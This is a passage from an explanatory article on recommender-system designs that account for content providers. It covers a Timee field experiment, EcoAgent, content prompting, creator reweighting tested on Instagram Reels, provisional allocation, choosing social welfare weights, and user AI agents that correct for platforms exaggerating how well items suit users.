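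On Timee, a firm creates a template for a job, such as dishwashing, and uses it to post shifts. Workers save templates as favourites and receive a notification when a new shift appears. The first to apply gets the shift. The existing policy was myopic. It showed each worker the 16 templates they were most likely to save, some of which rarely had any shifts. The new policy gives more exposure to templates with many shifts, especially unfilled ones.

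The team fitted the simulation to 2024 data from Hokkaido, with 838 templates and 1,000 workers. In the long run, the new policy raised the share of job-seekers who found work each round from 57.6% to 70.0%, and the share of places filled from 67.4% to 82.2%. It beat the old policy in every combination of market size and worker numbers the team tried.

From 12 January to 11 February 2026, workers in Aomori received the new policy, while those in neighbouring Iwate kept the old one. Sekiya and colleagues compared how much each prefecture changed relative to the ten days before 12 January.

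| Outcome | Simulation | Change in Aomori relative to Iwate |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Moves quickly to templates with more shifts | 0.57 more workers reached per recommended template per day |
| New favourites | Fall quickly | No detectable change |
| Matches between workers and shifts | Rise at once, then keep growing | About 9 more per day |
| Share of places filled | Rises, with more of the gain later | No detectable change (−0.2 percentage points) |

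Exposure changed in the expected direction, but this mainly confirms that the software worked, since the policy controls exposure directly. The simulation and field measures also differ. Simulated exposure moved towards templates that regularly post shifts, whereas the field figure covers every template the platform recommended at least once that day.

The result for favourites is a better test of the simulated workers. The estimate was a fall of 40 per day, with a margin of error too wide to rule out a rise. However, each recommendation became half a percentage point more likely to lead to a favourite. The new policy repeated templates less often, and workers were less likely to save a template they had already seen. The simulation had assumed that the chance of saving a template stayed the same however often a worker saw it. Simulating many market sizes could not have exposed this error,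 because every run made the same assumption.

Sekiya and colleagues suggest that the share of places filled stayed flat or fell because workers' lists of favourites change slowly. In their simulation of the transition, the gain in job-finding averages about 60% of its eventual size over the first 25 rounds, and about 85% over the first 75. They set the frequency of events in each round to match daily activity, but warn that rounds do not correspond exactly to days.

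A better explanation than delay alone is that Aomori and Iwate were already filling 84–85% of places, more than the new policy achieved in the simulation. They therefore had much less room for improvement than the simulated market. Real workers also find shifts by searching, which the simulation left out. Delay alone is unconvincing because the simulated fill rate should rise together with the job-finding rate. Both count the same matches, and the policy does not affect the number of job-seekers or posted places. If a round is roughly a day, the average fill rate should have been about nine points higher within a month, but the field estimate leaves room for a rise of only about one point.

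The rise in matches is encouraging but uncertain. Its 95% range is about 0.5 to 18 per day, which understates the uncertainty because each group had only one prefecture. Heavy snow or a large new employer in either prefecture could have produced a similar difference. More matches without a higher fill rate could also mean that firms in Aomori had posted more places.

### What would count as a successful long-run test

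The paper uses the transition simulation to interpret the field results, so the experiment did not test the simulation's prediction of a larger benefit later. To test that prediction, the team would have to fit the simulation to the markets in question and, before the rollout, publish the expected size and timing of the effect and what result would count as failure. For example, for prefectures that start with a fill rate of 67%, the existing simulation implies an average gain of about nine points over the first 25 rounds and 12 to 13 points over the first 75. The team would also have to state how many days a round represents.

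The test would then need several prefectures randomly assigned to each policy and followed for at least several months. It should compare the simulation's forecast with a simple alternative, such as assuming that the first month's effect will continue unchanged. If the simulation is no more accurate, it has added nothing to what a short experiment could show.

The simulation's intermediate steps should match the real market too. In the simulation, more jobs are filled because workers gradually save more templates that offer shifts. If the fill rate rose as forecast but workers had not saved more of these templates, the forecast would have been right for the wrong reason, and there would be little reason to trust it in another market.

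## Policies designed for the whole system

Constrained matching improves on the myopic policy by keeping valuable providers on the platform, but it treats their content as fixed. The four designs below also account for changes in what providers make or how hard they work on it.

| Design | What the platform observes | What it changes | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAgent | Past recommendations and the responses to them | The value it gives each recommendation | Simulation |
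| Content prompting | Demand for content that nobody makes yet | What it tells creators and the audience it promises them | Simulation |
| Reweighting | How satisfied each group of users is | Creators' rewards or reach | Simulation and a live test |
| Provisional allocation | The quality of each creator's content | How a creator's attention depends on quality | Proofs and simulation |

### Counting the benefit to the provider

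Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, propose EcoAgent, which scores each possible recommendation as

(1 − λ) × benefit to the user + λ × (benefit to the provider if recommended − benefit to the provider if not)

Both benefits include effects in later rounds. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores providers, to 1, which counts users only through their effect on providers. The difference in brackets is the provider's counterfactual lift. The platform can never observe both terms, because it either recommends the provider or does not. EcoAgent therefore trains a neural network that takes past recommendations and users' responses as input and predicts a provider's benefit. It runs the network with and without the new recommendation in the provider's history and subtracts the second prediction from the first to estimate the lift.

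Each recommendation passes over all the other providers, but the platform can compare the lifts, the benefit each provider gains from being recommended, and reach the same choice as if it compared totals across all providers. Suppose provider A's future benefit is 10 if the platform recommends A and 8 if it does not, while B's is 5 if recommended and 1 if not. Recommending A gives the two providers 10 + 1 = 11 in total, and recommending B gives them 8 + 5 = 13. The lifts are 2 for A and 4 for B, so they favour B by the same margin of 2. On a platform with a million providers, calculating the lift for each possible recommendation requires predictions for one provider instead of a million.

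This shortcut is exact only if a provider who is passed over reacts the same way no matter who is recommended instead. Competition can break that assumption. If recommending B leads B to make more videos on A's topic, A loses viewers it would have kept if the platform had recommended a cooking channel, and B's lift doesn't include that loss.

Zhan and colleagues tested EcoAgent on simulated markets with 50 users and 10 providers over 20 rounds. Providers made more content when their satisfaction rose, moved towards topics that users liked, and left when their satisfaction fell below a threshold. In the main tests, satisfaction grew with the logarithm of the attention a provider had received, so an extra unit of attention raised satisfaction most for the providers who had received the least. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds 0.69, while going from 100 to 101 adds 0.01.

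Giving providers more weight increased their satisfaction and the number who stayed. With λ up to about 0.6, users lost little, and at some values they did better than under a policy that ignored providers. With λ at 1, users did noticeably worse, though still better than with random recommendations.

The gains disappeared when each unit of attention was worth the same to every provider, because the lift in satisfaction was then no larger for providers in danger of leaving. In another test, half the providers gained more satisfaction per unit of attention than the rest. EcoAgent favoured them, which raised providers' total satisfaction but left fewer providers on the platform than a policy that ignored providers. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the lift in satisfaction with the lift in a provider's probability of staying.

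That change could matter even if returns diminish, as LinkedIn's data on feedback suggest they do. Suppose providers need 80 viewers to stay. An extra viewer would raise the satisfaction of a provider with 5 viewers more than that of one with 79, but would keep only the second from leaving. A real platform would also have to train EcoAgent differently, since here it learned by trying out policies on a steady supply of new simulated markets.

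### Telling creators what users are missing

EcoAgent influences creators only through the attention they receive. In *Content Prompting* (Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier, 2023), the platform tells creators directly which content users lack. Creators mainly see how their own audiences react, whereas the platform has data on everyone and can estimate how much users would like items that do not exist yet.

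Suppose a creator's benefit from a topic is their skill at it multiplied by the size of its audience, and they now get a benefit of 50 from cycling videos. They believe that their skill at hiking videos is 0.5 and that the audience would be 60, so they expect a benefit of only 30. Their skill is actually 0.8 and the audience would be 120, for a benefit of 96, but they don't find this out because they never make a hiking video.

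With a prompt, the recommender suggests a topic to a creator and promises a minimum audience for the next period. If the creator fully believes the promise, an audience of just over 100 is enough to persuade them to try hiking videos, because 0.5 × 100 equals the 50 they already earn. Once they have tried the topic, they know their real skill and audience and need no more promises.

Creators may not fully believe the platform, so the model averages their own estimate with the promise:

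expected audience = (1 − trust) × own estimate + trust × promise

With trust at 0.5, the platform would have to promise an audience of more than 140, but the real audience is 120. With trust at 0.8, it only has to promise more than 110. The platform therefore builds trust first, by correctly predicting the audience for videos the creator already makes. If a creator badly underestimates their skill, even full trust may not be enough. The platform can then suggest easier steps, such as snorkelling videos for someone who doubts they could make good scuba diving videos.

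Prompts to different creators can also conflict. Suppose two creators would each be better at the other's topic. If the platform moves them one at a time, both cover the same topic for a while and nobody covers the other topic, so it should prompt both at once. It also has to ensure it has enough viewers to keep all its promises to creators.

Prasad and colleagues compared prompting with the best policy that adjusted its matching but sent no prompts. Averaged over the whole simulation, prompting raised user welfare by 5.8% and 10.7% in two sets of invented markets, and by 3.3% and 3.5% in two sets based on MovieLens preferences. The gains varied widely across markets. Adjusting the matching alone raised welfare by 18% to 62% over a fixed matching, so prompts contributed the smaller part of the total improvement.

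These markets had at most 10 creators and 100 users. With 50 possible kinds of content instead of 20, the software found no workable plan in 12 hours. The method also assumes that the platform knows each creator's skills and beliefs. If the platform overestimates the demand for hiking videos, it has to break its promise or show the videos to people who don't want them. A prompt therefore moves some of the risk of a new topic from the creator to users.

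### Rewarding creators for reaching badly served users

A platform can make neglected users more valuable to creators instead of naming a topic for them to cover. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, with one user at a central point and four around it. Five creators made small random changes to their content and kept those that increased their reward. Users would have been best off with one creator each, but two creators stayed with the central user and another settled between two outer users, serving neither well. By moving further out, these creators would have lost more reward from the central user than they gained elsewhere. When the platform halved the reward for the central user, creators moved towards the neglected users.

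To do this on a larger scale, the platform divides users into groups and regularly updates each group's weight:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−α × satisfaction)

If two groups start with equal weights, their satisfaction is 0.9 and 0.3, and α is 0.5, the weights become 0.85 and 1.15 after rescaling. While satisfaction stays the same, the ratio of the second weight to the first grows by 35% with every update. Yao and colleagues prove that a small update of this kind raises welfare when there are many creators and the groups' tastes have nothing in common. The rule could plausibly raise welfare in other markets too, but this needs testing.

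The platform can use the weights to pay creators more for serving high-weight users, to spread those users' attention more evenly across their candidate items, or to give those users more candidates. In a simulation with 2,000 users, half of them in one large group, all 200 creators started near that group's tastes. Without intervention, welfare soon stopped rising, but all three methods eventually raised it above that level.

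Adding candidates worked best and helped groups of every size. Higher pay helped small groups but slightly hurt large ones. Spreading attention raised welfare on average but made it more unequal across groups. This fits the finding by Hron and colleagues that evenly spread attention makes specialising less rewarding, although the simulation did not test that explanation.

#### Three weeks on Instagram Reels

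Yao and colleagues then tested the method of adding candidates on Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video service. They gave the new policy to 3% of users and creators and kept the old one for another 3% of each. Users in each group saw only videos by that group's creators, and those creators reached only that group's users.

Normally, each user can receive only the 1% of new videos that match them best. In the treatment group, users with higher weights could receive a larger share, which rose in steps from 5% to 90%. The platform updated the weights daily for hundreds of user groups, based on recent changes in likes per view.

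| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Likes per view | +1.13% |
| Views of new videos | +0.76% |
| Views of videos less than two hours old | +3.7% |
| Topics watched per user | +0.71% |
| Daily active creators with over 1,000 followers | +0.17% |
| Other daily active creators | +0.06% |

Likes per view rose by 0.43% in the five largest user groups and by 1.36% in the smallest. Yao and colleagues report that the improvements for users were statistically significant, but they give neither significance levels nor margins of error for the changes among creators.

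Yao and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that many creators began to make more targeted videos. The test cannot show this, because the policy directly changed which new videos users received, so likes could have risen even if no creator had changed anything. The number of active popular creators changed by −0.2%, +0.24% and +0.48% in successive weeks. This could be the start of a response, but three figures without margins of error are weak evidence, and Yao and colleagues say that three weeks may have been too short for most creators to react. Comparing the topics that the two groups of creators uploaded would have been more informative.

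The gain could also be smaller on the full platform. In a market with only 3% of creators, the best 1% of new videos is a much smaller pool, so allowing more candidates may help more there than on the full platform.

### When creators build on each other's work

The first three designs assume that the quality of a creator's content does not depend on other creators' effort. Generative AI weakens this assumption, because creators can use models that train on or retrieve other people's content. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies how platforms should reward creators who benefit from each other's effort in this way.

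Suppose two creators can each work hard or coast, and hard work costs 0.2. Ben does original reporting, and Ada uses AI to build on it. The qualities of their content are as follows:

| | Ada's quality | Ben's quality |
|---|---|---|
| Both coast | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only Ada works | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Only Ben works | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both work | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the platform divides attention in proportion to quality, Ben raises his share from 50% to 75% by working hard while Ada does not. Ada then has reason to work hard too, because doing so raises her share from 25% to 60%. But Ben now gets 40% whether or not he works hard, so he stops. Without his reporting, hard work gains Ada only ten percentage points, so she stops as well, and the cycle begins again. Ohayon and colleagues prove that under either proportional or winner-takes-all rewards, there can be no equilibrium in which each creator settles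 on a level of effort.

Their remedy, provisional allocation, reserves a maximum share of attention for each creator and gives them that share multiplied by their own quality. If the platform reserves 45% for Ada and 55% for Ben, Ben gains 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 by working, whatever Ada does. If he works, Ada gains 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315 by working too. Both gains exceed the cost of working, so both work.

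The drawback is that Ada and Ben together receive only 73.5% of the available attention. Filler content takes up the rest, because giving that attention to a rival would bring back the competition that made Ben stop. Ohayon and colleagues measure welfare by the total quality of all content, so their measure does not count time spent on filler as a loss.

Provisional allocation provably always has an equilibrium. If there are several, one is at least as good as any other for every creator and for total quality. Finding the best shares is computationally hard, even approximately, but there are good methods for special cases. In large random networks of creators, a simple algorithm that supports the cheapest creators first comes close to the best result.

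The guarantee depends on the assumption that other people's work makes one's own effort more productive, as Ben's reporting does for Ada. AI may have the opposite effect if it lets someone produce a good summary of Ben's work with little effort. Ohayon and colleagues leave that case open. The platform also has to know how much creators benefit from one another, which would be hard to measure when the influence passes through a model trained on millions of works.

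### Choosing the weights

All of these designs need a definition of a good outcome. Boutilier and colleagues propose using a social choice function, a rule that combines the benefits to different people into a single objective. The function can also include aims for society, such as less polarisation. The following invented example has three users, two providers and three possible policies.

| Benefit to | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
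|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| User 2 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| User 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| All users | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Large provider | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Small provider | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All providers | 4 | 6 | 9 |

A platform that maximises users' total benefit chooses A. One that prioritises the worst-off user chooses B, where the lowest user benefit is 5, compared with 2 or 4 under the other policies. One that prioritises the worst-off provider chooses C. No policy is better for everybody, so better data alone cannot determine which one to choose.

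Each rule has a drawback. Maximising the total allows any loss to user 3 if the other users together gain slightly more. Protecting the worst-off user can impose large losses on others for a small gain, and would still select B if B gave user 1 only 5. Treating providers equally can waste users' attention on content that nobody likes.

Constrained matching helps providers only when doing so benefits users, while EcoAgent also counts the providers' own benefit. Counting it makes sense if a provider who loses their income has a legitimate complaint even when no user misses their work.

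A weighted sum like EcoAgent's combines these aims. In the example, it selects A when λ is below 0.33, B when λ is between 0.33 and 0.40, and C when λ is higher. But these thresholds depend on the units. If the platform rescales its measure of providers' benefit so that every value doubles, a λ of 0.3 selects C instead of A. For the same reason, the value of 0.6 from EcoAgent's simulations can't be assumed to suit a real platform. It is more useful to calculate the outcomes for many weights and let whoever is responsible choose among those outcomes.

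### Objections and replies

A company may have little interest in maximising user welfare. Its interests overlap with those of users and creators to the extent that unhappy ones leave, and Pinterest found that exploring fresh content improved user retention. But a company can also profit from unwanted habits and from advertisements that users would rather not see. The designs above would serve that goal equally well, because they optimise whatever measure the platform chooses. They give a willing platform ways to improve the system, but they do not give it a reason to do so.

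Even a platform that wants to improve users' welfare cannot observe it directly. The Reels test used likes per view as a proxy for satisfaction. It compared each group with its own average over the previous two days, so that a group that rarely presses the like button would not seem badly served. But this comparison could not distinguish a group that was badly served every day from one that was well served every day. Platforms can supplement clicks with surveys and long-term retention, and can check whether a policy also improves measures it was not designed to improve. If likes rise while survey answers get worse, the policy is probably optimising the wrong thing.

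Creators may also exploit the rules. Under EcoAgent, a creator can benefit from posting only after a boost, since this makes the boost look more effective. A creator could also pretend to be unsure to get a bigger promise from a prompting system, or use clickbait to collect likes from a group with a high weight. The platform can make this harder by estimating responses from many similar creators, so that one creator's behaviour hardly affects their own treatment. This works less well for star creators, because few others are similar to them. Prasad and colleagues assume that creators do not try to influence the platform's policy, so their results do not cover such behaviour.

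Finally, some users get worse recommendations so that others can get better ones, as in the six-user example of constrained matching. A real platform handles many requests from each user, so it could spread the losses by redirecting each user only occasionally, when the second-best match is almost as good. It could also cap each user's total loss. The myopic policy hurts some users too, such as the one whose only suitable provider left, so a platform that avoids subsidies still faces the question of who should lose.

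### When platforms compete for a user's AI agent

Competition might give platforms a stronger reason to serve users, particularly if switching takes no effort. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (November 2026), Zheng, Hong and colleagues examine a market in which each user has an AI agent that asks several platforms for recommendations and picks one. The platforms cannot change their items, but they can exaggerate how well the items suit the user.

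Suppose four platforms offer items worth 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to a user who previously relied on the second. If all four claim their item is worth 1, a perfect match, the agent can only choose at random, and the user gets 0.5 on average. That is less than the 0.6 the user would get by staying with the second platform, even though the first offers 0.9. Exaggeration by every platform is an equilibrium, because a platform that alone made an honest claim would be less likely to be chosen.

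The agent can protect its user by remembering how much each platform has overstated. After the user consumes an item, the agent updates its correction for that platform:

new correction = old correction + η × (latest overstatement − old correction)

If η is 0.2 and a platform claims 1 for items worth 0.3, the correction grows from 0.14 after one purchase to 0.62 after ten. The corrected score is then 0.38, close to the true value, so the agent can tell platforms apart even if they all keep claiming 1.

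Each purchase reveals the truth about only one platform, so a larger market takes longer to learn. Zheng and colleagues prove that users do at least as well on average as on their original platforms after

n × Ψ / (G − δ/(2ν))

interactions each. Here n is the number of platforms, and G is the average gain if agents knew every item's true value. The randomness of agents' choices is ν, while δ limits how much any platform's overstatement varies. Ψ, the cost of learning about one platform, depends on ν and η.

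With ν at 0.1 and η at 0.2, Ψ is about 13.4. If the gain G is 0.1 and overstatement never varies, the guarantee requires about 540 interactions with four platforms and 2,100 with sixteen. The guarantee disappears if overstatement varies by even δ = 0.02, because δ/(2ν) then equals G. Few real markets are likely to have overstatement this uniform, since even a platform that always claims 1 overstates poor items more than good ones.

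Users can benefit sooner than the theorem guarantees, and in markets where the guarantee does not apply. In one simulation that met the theorem's conditions, users were ahead after 128 interactions, although the theorem guaranteed this only after 1,465. In a broader synthetic market where platforms learned how much to exaggerate, users gained an average of 0.048 on a 0-to-1 scale over 4,096 interactions, but about a third did worse than on their original platform.

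A simulation based on musical instruments sold on Amazon showed no clear average gain from competition among platforms. With 16 platforms, the best item was only 0.039 better than the original platform's, compared with 0.178 in the synthetic market. Randomness in agents' choices reduced the benefit by 0.046, more than the wider selection added. The average gain became positive when Zheng and colleagues estimated value from users' ratings instead of the similarity between products and users' profiles.

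Their model leaves out providers' decisions, and competition for each request could make it harder to support providers. A platform that offers one user a slightly worse match to keep a niche provider active may lose that request to a rival with a better match. If the provider also sells through the rival, the rival's users benefit from the provider staying active without having to accept worse matches. Agents that compare only the current items would then push platforms back towards the myopic policy.
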